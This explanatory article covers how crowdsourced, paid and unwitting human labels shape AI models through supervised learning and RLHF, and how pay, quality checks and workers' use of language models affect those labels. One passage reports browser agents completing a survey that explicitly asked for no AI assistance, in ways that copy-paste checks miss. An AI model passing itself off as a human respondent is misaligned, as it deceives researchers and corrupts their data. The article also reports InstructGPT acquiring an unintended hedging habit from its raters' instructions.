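# How unwitting and crowdsourced labels shape what AI models learn to value

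## Where labels come from and how models learn from them

AI models learn much of their behaviour from labels. A label is a recorded human judgment that developers use to train or test a model, such as the category of a photograph, a rating from one to five, or a choice between two answers. Anyone whose judgment becomes a label is a labeller, whether they are paid, volunteer, or don't know it is happening. An unwitting label comes from something a person did for another purpose, such as a click, an upvote or a solved CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs). The circumstances in which people make these judgments can affect how a model later answers its users.

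InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human judgments and presented in 2022, illustrates how labels shape a model's answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes its reply to a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The pumpkin very likely explodes, but InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, listed the ball's weight and the pumpkin's material among the unknowns, and mentioned the pumpkin's destruction only at the end.

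InstructGPT's hedging about the pumpkin probably began with the roughly 40 contractors who ranked answers for OpenAI. Their instructions told them to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about the limits of what one knows, and contractors who followed that instruction may have tended to favour answers that hedged. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the contractors' rankings, then trained InstructGPT to score well with that model, which would have passed the tendency on. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is the cause, but they write that the exact effect of different instructions on labels and models still needs study. They picked the example to show a fault in InstructGPT, though GPT-3 without the extra training did worse on the same question, answering that pumpkins are strong magnets.

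Tracing a fault like this requires knowing a label's provenance: who made it, why, under what conditions and with what knowledge of its use. OpenAI found its contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They had passed a screening test that partly measured how often they agreed with OpenAI's researchers, and they could ask those researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe the result as a model that follows the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the labellers and the researchers, rather than "human values" in general.

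According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), researchers at Anthropic in 2022 mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They selected workers for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, without testing for agreement. A DeepMind team that year asked labellers whether an answer broke specific rules, such as a ban on financial advice. Depending on the laboratory, a mark against an answer could therefore mean that it broke a rule, fell short of OpenAI's guidelines, or was disliked by one crowd worker.

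### Who the labellers are

The main kinds of labeller differ in whether they know they are labelling, whether they are paid, and whether they are attending to the task.

Paid crowd workers, such as those on Amazon's online task market Mechanical Turk, know that they are labelling, but their attention varies. Contracted experts, whom developers hire for skills such as mathematics or programming, also know that they are labelling, and the work generally demands their full attention. Volunteers label knowingly and attentively without pay, usually because they care about the goal. Quinn and Bederson, in *Human Computation* (2011), describe the thousands who searched more than 560,000 satellite images for the missing computer scientist Jim Gray. Users who press a reaction button, such as the thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, know that they are giving an opinion but not always how it will be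 used. They are unpaid and busy with something else. People whose clicks or posts a company harvests typically do not know that they are labelling, are not paid for it, and are focused on their own purposes.

These questions don't always have clear answers, especially the question of what people know. A person can know that a task produces data without knowing how the data will be used. Some data workers are paid to record their voices or upload family pictures, and according to Williams and Miceli's *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (2023), nobody tells them what kind of system will learn from the material. Chatbot users may know more if they read the documentation. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, lists feedback sent through thumbs and feedback buttons among the sources of user data.

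"Implicit feedback" is an older computer science term for judgments that people give without meaning to. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) explains that the term comes from research on search engines. It covers cases where people assess items to get their own task done and may not know that anyone is using the assessment. Search companies, for example, have used logs of what people typed and clicked to correct later users' spelling. The survey *Crowdsourcing Systems on the World-Wide Web* calls these "piggyback" systems because they exploit traces that people leave in a service built for something else. reCAPTCHA similarly used people's answers to CAPTCHAs to transcribe old books.

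Deliberate ratings and clicks should be interpreted differently. A person who rates an answer is trying to teach the system something, whereas *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes implicit feedback as a by-product of people pursuing their own goals. A click on a search result, for example, shows that somebody wanted to look at the page, but the system's designers can only infer that the page was any good. Optional feedback also needs careful interpretation, because users rather than developers choose which items to judge. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an optional thumb up or down tends to signal a very strong reaction.

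Training sets often mix labels from all of these sources. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) used the RLHFlow collection in its experiments, which holds close to 800,000 comparisons. Of these, 115,396 come from people who compared answers in conversations, 93,301 from interactions on the discussion site Reddit, and 340,025 from GPT-4, an OpenAI model used in place of a human judge. Once merged, the entries all have the same format, with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one.

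Outsiders can seldom determine the makeup of such a mixture for a commercial model. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no information in Google's reports on its early Gemini models about how much human preference data was used or whether it was filtered. Google mentioned diversity of gender, age and ethnicity in "certain" data work but did not specify whether that work included collecting preferences. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a continually updated textbook, that the balance between human and AI judgments used to train the latest models is unknown, although leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

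Researchers can document labelling more fully. For the Community Alignment dataset, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gives the number of labellers (3,603), their five countries of residence, their hourly rates ($28 to $90) and the wording of their instructions, which were to give their own opinion and disregard what the company might value.

### Learning from labelled examples

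The simplest way to use labels is supervised learning. A developer feeds the model an item, compares its guess with the stored label, and adjusts the model's parameters (often billions of numbers) so that its next guess on a similar item is closer to the label. After many rounds, the model can also handle new items, as long as they resemble the ones it was trained on. Training treats every label as correct, so if labellers regularly marked sarcastic comments as hostile, a model that does the same scores better in training than one that classifies them correctly.

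The items used for these adjustments make up the training set. Developers hold back others as a test set, to see how the model does on material it wasn't trained on. For InstructGPT, OpenAI divided the prompts by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both sets. But the contractors whose rankings trained the model also carried out the main evaluations, though OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first during training and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. As a check, OpenAI hired a second group who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. This is fair evidence that the model had not merely adapted to the quirks of 40 people, but it does not rule out a leaning that both groups shared.

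### Preference pairs, reward models and RLHF

Supervised learning trains a model to copy a given answer, but many requests, such as how to sleep better, have no single right answer. People can instead compare two answers, and as Lambert points out, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Each comparison is recorded as a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person preferred. If both answers are wrong, the label marks only the less bad one. The label also usually leaves out how strongly the person preferred it. Some early projects let labellers choose among eight degrees of preference, then reduced each choice to "A" or "B" for training.

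Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns these pairs into behaviour. Lambert divides it into three steps, and InstructGPT supplies the quantities:

1. Developers train a language model to follow requests, using supervised learning on good examples. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts, with example answers from its labellers.
2. They collect preferences and train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and for reasons of cost most comparisons came from one contractor only.
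3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels at all, and added a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step one.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the labeller, and whatever it learned from the comparisons, good or bad, shapes the training. The effect can be large. OpenAI's evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

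Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts two scores into a probability. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where exp is the exponential function. Suppose a hedging answer about the pumpkin scores 2 and a direct one scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 gives 0.73. The formula thus predicts that labellers will choose the hedging answer in 73 comparisons out of 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference counts. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95.

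Training reverses this calculation, starting from the recorded choices and adjusting the reward model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. If labellers had picked the hedging answer 73 times in 100, the two answers' scores would end up roughly one point apart. Real data are about this noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the others' choices with 69.6 per cent accuracy.

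A one-point gap between two answers' scores reflects how often people chose one over the other, but not why. The gap would be the same whether labellers found the hedging answer more honest or had simply read in their instructions that humility earns marks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, says the score represents "whatever aspects of the response" the labeller was using on the examples collected. The data do not determine what the score should be beyond those examples.

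### What it means for a model to "value" something

Here, a model's values are the things that its training scores more highly and that it then consistently prefers in its answers. This definition implies nothing about inner experience. By this definition, InstructGPT valued hedging if its reward model scored hedging answers higher and InstructGPT then hedged across many questions. One reply about a pumpkin would not be enough to establish that. The definition also covers values that nobody intended, such as the habit of evasion that OpenAI may have produced by asking for humility.

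Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether the values a model learns from labels reflect anything the labellers cared about. They argue that decades of behavioural research show that people readily answer questions on which they hold no opinion, or make up a preference on the spot from cues in the wording, and that this is common for the moral judgments that matter most in training AI. In tests on two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Most verdicts stayed the same, but the mean ratings shifted by over 13 points on a scale of 100. Random inconsistency should have moved the averages little, so the shift indicates that the inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions.

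### Random and systematic error

A jar of jelly beans illustrates the difference between errors that scatter and errors that lean one way. When hundreds of people guess how many beans it holds, some guess far too high and others far too low, but the average is usually close to the true count. Quinn and Bederson, who use this example, stress that people must guess independently so that their mistakes do not all lean the same way. Scattered mistakes are random errors, which are unrelated to the content of the item and tend to cancel out across people.

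Now suppose the jar has a false bottom, so it looks fuller than it is and nearly everybody guesses too high. Another thousand guesses will not help, because the average will settle more firmly on the wrong number. A mistake that many people make in the same direction on the same kind of item is called a systematic error.

Labels contain both random and systematic errors. A tired contractor who clicks on A when he meant B makes a random error, which a colleague's slip in the other direction will offset. Contractors make a systematic error when they all follow the same instruction to reward humility, even on questions with a plain answer. If OpenAI had hired 400 people instead of 40 and given them the same instructions, the reward model would only have measured their preference for hedging more precisely.

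## How pay and attention affect a label

A contractor may click on the wrong answer because he is tired or hurrying. Many labellers earn a fixed sum for each item, so they can earn more by working faster. A useful model is that paid labellers decide how much effort to put in by weighing the money against the trouble.

Suppose a company pays $0.05 for every comment a labeller marks as hostile or harmless. A careful labeller who takes 30 seconds over each comment labels 120 in an hour and earns $6. Someone who guesses in 5 seconds labels 720 and earns $36. If nobody checks, guessing pays six times as much, although about half of the guesser's labels will be wrong.

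Now suppose the company already knows the right label for one comment in ten, and closes the account of anyone who gets three of these wrong. A guesser gets half of them wrong, or one in every 20 comments overall, so the account lasts about 60 comments. The guesser will have earned $3 in five minutes, which would have taken a careful labeller half an hour.

Whether this deters anyone depends on what the account is worth to them. If opening a new one takes a minute, the guesser can start again every six minutes and make $30 an hour. If it takes 25 minutes, guessing pays $6 an hour, the same as honest work. Someone with a long record on the platform and no other job to turn to has much more to lose than someone who just signed up.

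The three-failure rule also removes honest labellers. Someone who gets 95 per cent of the test comments right fails one test in every 200 comments, and would lose the account after about 600 comments, or five hours of careful work. A company can avoid this by judging labellers on the share of tests they fail instead of the total, but it then needs more test comments to tell a guesser from an unlucky beginner.

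Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, express the labeller's choice as a formula. For a task with a base payment p and a possible bonus b, a worker who produces work of quality q expects a benefit of

U(q) = p × P(base | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

where c(q) is the cost of the effort and the two P terms are the worker's own estimates of the chance of receiving each payment for work of that quality. The worker picks the quality that makes U largest. Because these estimates are only beliefs, two people on the same pay may try harder or less hard depending on how closely they think someone will check. When Ho and colleagues promised some proofreaders their base pay for finding a single spelling mistake, those proofreaders found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average than people who had received no such promise. Fear of rejection had probably made the others more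 careful.

### What labellers earn

The best measurements of pay come from Mechanical Turk, which Amazon ran from 2005 until September 2026. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017), Hara, Adams and colleagues analysed logs of 3.8 million tasks that 2,676 workers took on between 2014 and early 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 per cent earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

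The average client paid $11.58 an hour for completed work, but low-paying clients posted far more of it. Workers also earned nothing for almost a third of their logged hours, which they spent on tasks they gave up without submitting, perhaps because the instructions were poor or the page was broken. They weren't paid for the time they spent looking for the next task either.

These logs come from people who chose to install a browser plugin that displayed hourly rates, so they may not represent all workers. The logs show how strong the reason to hurry was, but they don't record accuracy, so they can't show how much hurrying damaged the labels.

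Some recent academic projects have paid much better. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) offered $12 an hour for labelling quotations about COVID vaccination, and *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) offered $15 an hour for answering a survey about drones and privacy. The Community Alignment labellers earned even more.

An advertised hourly rate is often an estimate, because clients usually guess how long a task will take and pay a flat sum, and people's speeds vary widely. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim and Huang (2024) cite one case where this led to overpayment by 168 per cent and another where it led to underpayment by 16 per cent. They also limited how long workers could look at each image in a classification task. Extra viewing time made less and less difference to overall performance, though some images remained hard to classify under the limit. If hurried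 mistakes cluster on the same difficult images, they are not purely random, even when every worker is trying.

Paying labellers for the hours they work removes the direct reward for rushing. But *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that commercial labelling firms may run like call centres, with productivity quotas that push hourly workers to hurry anyway.

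### Whether higher pay buys better labels

Early experiments suggested that higher pay increased the number of labels workers produced but not their quality. Mason and Watts (2009) had workers put images in order and find words in a jumble of letters. Ho and colleagues recount that better-paid workers completed more tasks but did no better on each. Those workers also thought the work deserved more pay, so a higher rate did not necessarily feel generous.

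Ho and colleagues got a different result with proofreading. They planted 20 spelling mistakes in each article and offered 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk $0.50 each to find them. Some were then told they would get another $1 whatever they did, and these workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those who stayed on $0.50. Others were offered the extra $1 only if they found 75 per cent of the mistakes other workers had found. This group improved by the same amount, at an average cost of $0.97 a person instead of $1.50.

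In a follow-up, a five-cent bonus made little difference, while larger bonuses helped, with diminishing returns. Those diminishing returns may explain why *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* found that the size of a bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort. Ho and colleagues note that even the smallest bonus in that experiment was four times the base pay, and that every group was offered one, so all of the workers may already have been trying as hard as they could. The experiment did find that people worked better when the bonus rose from one task to the next and worse when it fell, so they seem to have judged each bonus against the previous one.

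Higher pay also improves work only where extra effort does. Proofreaders who spent an extra minute found 0.42 more mistakes on average, and people comparing pairs of pictures also did better with more time and with higher pay. Transcribing handwriting was different because workers already got 95.2 per cent of words right, which left little room for improvement. They got only 75.4 per cent right with short recordings of heavily accented speech, but neither time nor bonuses made a clear difference, probably because most workers could not make out the remaining words however much they were paid.

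Ho and colleagues explain that their results differ from Mason and Watts's partly because of what workers believed. In the earlier experiments, the tasks were easy or the instructions made clear what was expected, so people did acceptable work even for low pay. The proofreaders did not know how many mistakes they had to find to avoid rejection, and a larger payment gave them a reason to make sure they found enough.

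All of these experiments used tasks with answers that the researchers could check. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* raises the lack of such answers as a problem for social scientists, who ask people to behave normally and cannot verify that they do. Preference pairs have the same problem. Someone who spends an extra minute comparing two answers to a question about sleep may make a more considered choice, but there is no planted mistake to count. The experiments therefore give good evidence that pay can improve proofreading, but much weaker evidence about how it affects the judgments used in RLHF.

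### Checking the labellers

Gold questions are items with known answers, like the test comments in the opening example. A client collects items whose labels it trusts, usually because experts labelled them or earlier labellers agreed on them. It scatters these among the ordinary items, compares each person's answers with the trusted labels, and removes or retrains labellers who get too many wrong.

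*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* took four test questions from quotations on which earlier labellers had agreed very strongly. In one, a speaker describes encouraging their sons and daughter to vaccinate the grandchildren, and the right label is "Family & Friends". Almost anyone who reads the quotation will get this right, so it is a good test of whether people are reading. But someone who works properly on the easy quotations and guesses on the ambiguous ones will also pass.

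On harder gold questions, a labeller can give a reasonable answer and still be marked wrong, because the stored answer may be only one of several reasonable readings. For example, someone who knows a certain insult as a term of affection among friends would fail a question that lists it as hostile. Labellers can also pass by luck when there are few questions. Someone who guesses on four questions with two options each has a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right, and almost a 1 in 3 chance of getting at least three.

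#### Attention checks

Opinion questions have no gold answer, so clients often use attention checks, which are instructions hidden among the questions, such as "choose 'disagree' for the third option." Anyone who reads the instruction can follow it, whatever their views or knowledge. But the check measures attention only at that moment. A person who skims everything else may happen to notice it, and a careful person may miss it after an interruption.

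A simple check can remove many of the wrong people. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question about a paragraph that participants had just read. Of the 46 people the researchers suspected of using a language model, 67.4 per cent answered correctly, compared with 90.9 per cent of the other 153. Excluding everyone who failed would have removed about 15 suspects and 14 people not under suspicion, and left 31 suspects in the data. Exclusion rates can be much higher, reaching 46.8 per cent in an experiment by Juzek and Ward.

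#### Approval ratings

Mechanical Turk also gave every worker an approval rate, the share of their submitted tasks that clients had accepted. A client could bar workers whose rate was below a chosen minimum. About 1.3 million of the 3.5 million tasks that Hara and colleagues analysed had such a minimum.

The approval rate was a weak guide to quality because clients rejected so little. Clients had approved 99.4 per cent of the tasks whose outcome Hara and colleagues could see. Workers may have helped keep this figure high by abandoning tasks they expected a client to reject. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), the platform also automatically approved any work that a client had not reviewed within 30 days, so a guess that nobody checked could raise a worker's approval rate.

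Rejection was still a serious threat to new workers. For someone who has submitted 100 tasks, two rejections lower the approval rate to 98 per cent, which fails a requirement of "over 98", while someone with 10,000 tasks can have 199 rejected and still qualify. One client who rejects a whole batch can shut a beginner out of much of the market, whether or not the work was bad.

Kauffman's *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) describes such mass rejections from her time as a worker and as an organiser for the workers' group Turkopticon. It also lists suspensions by faulty algorithms and bans on people who shared an internet address, including members of the same household. Starting on 16 May 2024, Amazon suspended hundreds of workers for reasons unrelated to their labelling. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation*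 (2024) attributes the suspensions to a suspected fault in Amazon's payments system.

#### Comparing labellers with one another

A client without known answers can still reward or punish workers according to how their answers compare with other people's. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarises a study in which John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw tested a range of incentives on workers. Penalising disagreement was one of the two best methods, raising the average score by almost half a correct answer from the 2.08 scored by the group with no special incentive. Social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect.

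Plain agreement is easy to exploit, though. If everybody marks every comment as hostile, they all agree and nobody has to read anything. Peer prediction is a family of scoring methods designed to prevent this. The version that Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, build on works roughly like this for a two-way question:

1. Pick a comment that Ana and Ben have both labelled. If their labels match, Ana gains a point.
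2. Compare Ana's label for that comment with Ben's label for a different one. If these match, she loses a point.
3. Repeat this with many comments and other labellers, and take the average.

If Ana always answers "hostile", or if she guesses, she gains and loses points equally often and ends up near zero. Now suppose half the comments are hostile, and Ana and Ben each label 90 per cent of all comments correctly, making their mistakes independently. Their answers match on the same comment 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and on different comments 50 per cent of the time, so Ana's average score is 0.32 (0.82 − 0.50).

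Language models undermine this arrangement. If Ana and Ben both paste the comments into the same model and copy its answers, their labels match every time on the same comment but still only half the time on different comments. Ana then scores 0.5, which is more than she scored by being careful.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the client also ask a language model for labels and, in step 2, compare only comments to which the model gave the same label. Two people who copied the model then match every time, whether their labels are for the same comment or different ones, so they score zero. Careful labellers still gain points by noticing things that the model missed. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time and makes its mistakes independently of theirs, Ana and Ben score about 0.2 when they do the work themselves.

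The method works less well if workers copy from a different model whose answers the client's model does not predict. Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels with five commonly used models. Their tests used simulated cheats, and they concluded that the method could catch people who simply copy or guess on some items, but not necessarily people who combine the model's answers with their own in more elaborate ways.

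Honest people can also score badly. A careful labeller who reads comments differently from most others will seldom match them, and one who sincerely agrees with the language model will look like someone copying it. A systematic error that most labellers make but the model does not will earn those labellers points.

### Labellers who use language models

Workers who earn a fixed sum per task can answer carefully, guess, or use a language model, which can produce a plausible answer in seconds that will often pass the checks. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that between 33 and 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers had used one in a text summarisation task. They based the estimate on a text classifier and recordings of what workers typed.

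Xu and Malkin looked for the same behaviour in July and August 2025, using surveys on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform aimed mainly at academic researchers. They recorded copying and pasting, and flagged participants who copied text from the survey and pasted in a longer passage from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. On the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8 per cent of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7 per cent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Participants in both groups had approval rates above 98 per cent, so that threshold did not screen out the people they flagged.

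The samples are small, and Xu and Malkin could not independently confirm who had used a language model. Some people write their answers in another program and paste them in, and some of those who admitted using AI may have been clicking at random. But a gap of more than 75 percentage points is too large for a few misclassifications to explain. Xu and Malkin also found that 40.8 per cent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, which may mean that some of them were working together. An address alone is poor evidence against any one person, as Kauffman's account of household bans shows.

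The suspects' answers differed from those of the other participants. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspects chose a scientist, and several of these picked Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other participants chose a scientist. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, 29.6 per cent of the other participants wanted it deleted, compared with 11.1 per cent of the suspects. A researcher who took all the answers as human would have underestimated the share of people who wanted deletion.

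Preventing participants from using language models is difficult. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5 per cent of participants may still have used one. Many of the rest did not answer properly. In 29.4 per cent of responses, people gave answers such as "yes" to open questions or wrote something irrelevant, like "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. On Prolific, AI use fell from 8 per cent to none when people were asked not to use it, but with 50 people in each group this could be chance.

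Software that operates a web browser by itself makes pasting unnecessary. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three such agents to fill out the survey, with no other instructions. Perplexity's agent completed it in all ten attempts, Anthropic's Claude in five and Google's Gemini in none. When the survey asked for answers without AI assistance, Claude declined in all 30 attempts, which used various instructions, while Perplexity finished in seven of 30. Claude's typing produced no copy or paste events, so the main detection method would have missed it.

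Researchers who suspect AI use often act on weak evidence. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of these had seen signs of language models in their data. They most often cited an AI-like style or unusually fast completion. Yet the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took longer than the others (a median of about ten minutes against six), though that difference could be chance. Of the 44 researchers, 38.6 per cent had rejected submissions and the same share had blocked workers, which damages the reputation of anyone they misjudged. Another 13.6 per cent had kept suspected answers without treating them differently.

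Most of this research concerns written answers. A preference label is only a choice between two answers, so there is no writing style to examine. Someone who asks a chatbot which answer is better can click on it without pasting any text.

### The end of Mechanical Turk and what replaced it

Amazon once advertised Mechanical Turk as "artificial artificial intelligence", because people did the tasks that computers could not. According to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026), the company tried in 2018 to market it instead as a source of labels for AI training. Amazon stopped accepting new clients on 30 July 2026, announced the closure in late August and shut the platform permanently on 30 September.

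Amazon gave no reason for closing Mechanical Turk beyond an "assessment". The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites Amazon's documentation for a figure of more than 500,000 workers, but the company did not disclose how many were still active. Krista Pawloski, another Turkopticon organiser, said the platform had been in decline for years as workers moved to competitors. Scale AI, Prolific and the recruitment company Mercor are among the companies now finding people to train models. The Next Web describes a shift from tasks that paid a few cents to expert labelling and work by selected workforces.

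Better pay increases both what a worker could lose by cheating and the temptation to do it. An expert who earns $60 an hour for 20 hours a week risks $1,200 a week by cheating, whereas the guesser in the opening example lost an account worth very little. But if a task pays $30 and should take half an hour, the expert can use a language model to finish it in five minutes and earn the equivalent of $360 an hour. Expert work is also harder to check, because the client needs another expert to write the gold questions.

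Experts help when labellers lack the ability to do a task, as with the accented recordings in Ho and colleagues' experiment, but they are not always necessary. Velutharambath and colleagues cite work from 2008 in which the merged answers of non-experts were as good as experts' answers on several language tasks. Expertise also does not stop people from using language models. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that reviewers of scientific papers have done so, and nine of the 155 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey said they had used AI to fill out parts of it. The survey had not asked them to avoid AI.

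Well-supervised labellers can also share a leaning. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors, for example, may have favoured hedging. Higher pay would not have corrected that, and might have made them follow their instructions more faithfully.

Developers can avoid the problem of effort altogether by having an AI model produce the labels, as GPT-4 did for part of the RLHFlow collection. A model does not rush because it earns by the item. The remaining question is how far its judgments resemble those of the people it replaces, and He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, found that this depends on the task. They removed one human labeller at a time from a group, put a language model's labels in that person's place, and measured how much the group's agreement changed. Their measure was Krippendorff's alpha,

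α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement they observed and D_e is the disagreement they would expect by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. With film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, agreement stayed close enough for the model to count as statistically equivalent to a human labeller. With items from PolitiFact, a site that checks political claims, He and colleagues could not establish equivalence.

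Even the MovieLens result doesn't rule out a consistent bias, because alpha measures how much labellers agree overall. A model could broadly agree with a group while consistently overrating one kind of film. This would shift the average only a little if the model were one labeller among several, but if a developer used it for every label, there would be no human ratings to offset the bias.

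## Labels taken from games, CAPTCHAs, clicks and upvotes

Developers can also avoid paying for effort by collecting labels from people who are busy with something else, such as playing a game, logging in to a website or searching for a recipe. These people don't earn more by rushing. But they are pursuing their own goals, so their actions make useful labels only if pursuing those goals also reveals what the developer wants to know.

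### The ESP Game

In 2003, when software could recognise very few objects in photographs, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University put a game online that got strangers to label pictures. They called it the ESP Game, after extrasensory perception, because players had to guess what someone else was thinking. Von Ahn and Dabbish (2004), in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, describe a round like this:

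1. The server pairs two players at random and shows both of them the same picture. They cannot communicate.
2. Each player types guesses at what the other is typing. One might try "purse", "bag" and "brown" while the other tries "handbag" and then "purse".
3. "Purse" now appears on both lists, so it becomes a label for the picture. The players score points and move on. They have two and a half minutes, with a large bonus for agreeing on 15 pictures.
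4. "Purse" becomes a taboo word for that picture. The next pair to see it may not type the word, its plural or any phrase containing it, so they have to agree on something else. A picture can collect up to six taboo words.

The two players have only the picture in common, so describing it is the easiest way to match, even though nobody tells them to. Players could also match by agreeing beforehand to type "a" every time, much as paid labellers could all mark every comment as hostile. Von Ahn and Dabbish made this difficult by pairing people at random and refusing to pair two players with the same internet address. If many people adopted this strategy anyway, the server could pair them with recordings of earlier games, in which nobody had typed "a".

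In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures, and 33 of them played for more than 50 hours each. The labels described the pictures well. Fifteen people who had not played looked at 20 pictures, each with the first six words that players had agreed on. They said they would use an average of 5.1 of the six words to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and that only 1.7 per cent of the words had nothing to do with the picture. Another 15 people wrote their own descriptions of 20 pictures, and the three words they used most often for each picture were always among the game's labels. But both tests used only pictures with more than five labels, so they left out any that players had found hard to agree on.

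Players score by typing what a stranger is likely to type, which rewards common knowledge over expertise. A birdwatcher who recognises a dunnock will do better typing "bird". Von Ahn and Dabbish expected most players to label photographs of university staff "man" or "woman", although students at the university could have named them. Taboo words push players towards more specific terms, but Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic argue in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that the game still encourages obvious labels. Many of these can be predicted from the labels a picture already has, so they add little information.

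The labels also depend on when people play. Von Ahn and Dabbish planned to put fully labelled pictures back into the game after several months, because associations change. They gave the example of a picture of Michael Jackson, which players might once have labelled "superstar" and might now label "criminal". A player could enter either word as a good guess at what a stranger was thinking, even though neither describes what is visible in the photograph.

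### How reCAPTCHA transcribed books

Von Ahn also worked on reCAPTCHA, which took its labels from people trying to get into a website. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008), in *reCAPTCHA*, explain how it extracted a transcription from someone who only wanted to create an email account or buy a ticket:

1. Two text-recognition programs read a scanned page. If they disagree about a word, or the word isn't in the dictionary, the system marks it as suspicious.
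2. The system shows the suspicious word to a visitor beside a control word, whose spelling it already knows. It distorts both and puts them in random order.
3. If the visitor types the control word correctly, the system lets them in and records their other answer as a guess at the suspicious word.
4. Each visitor's guess counts as one vote and each program's guess as half a vote. The system accepts a spelling once it has at least 2.5 votes.

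If the suspicious word is "morning", one of the two programs has read it correctly, and the first two visitors type "morning", that spelling has 2.5 votes and the system accepts it. If neither program read it correctly, a third visitor must agree. Two visitors were enough for about 68 per cent of words. If six visitors asked for a different pair of words before any spelling was accepted, the system marked the word as unreadable.

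Visitors did not know which word was the control, so the safest way to get in was to type both correctly. Anyone who guessed the control word could type nonsense for the other, but later visitors would outvote them.

Von Ahn and colleagues measured reCAPTCHA's accuracy against professional transcriptions of 50 New York Times articles published between 1860 and 1970. reCAPTCHA got 99.1 per cent of the words right, with 216 errors in 24,080 words, while a standard text-recognition program got 83.5 per cent right. The professionals had made 189 errors, which the researchers corrected before the comparison.

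The 99.1 per cent accuracy is for the whole system, not just the visitors' typing. It covers every word in the articles, including the majority that the programs read without help, and it was measured after a final clean-up step that improved the result. Many of the remaining errors were not the visitors' fault. Most commonly, the programs had divided up the page incorrectly, and in some cases both programs had missed a word entirely, so no visitor ever saw it.

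Voting removes most typing slips but not misreadings that visitors share. Von Ahn and colleagues added the clean-up step because visitors made "a variety of predictable mistakes". The voting rule could also reinforce a shared mistake. When the first three visitors agreed on a spelling that neither program had produced, the word became a control word, used to test later visitors. If all three had read a faded "modern" as "modem", the next visitor to read it correctly would have failed the test.

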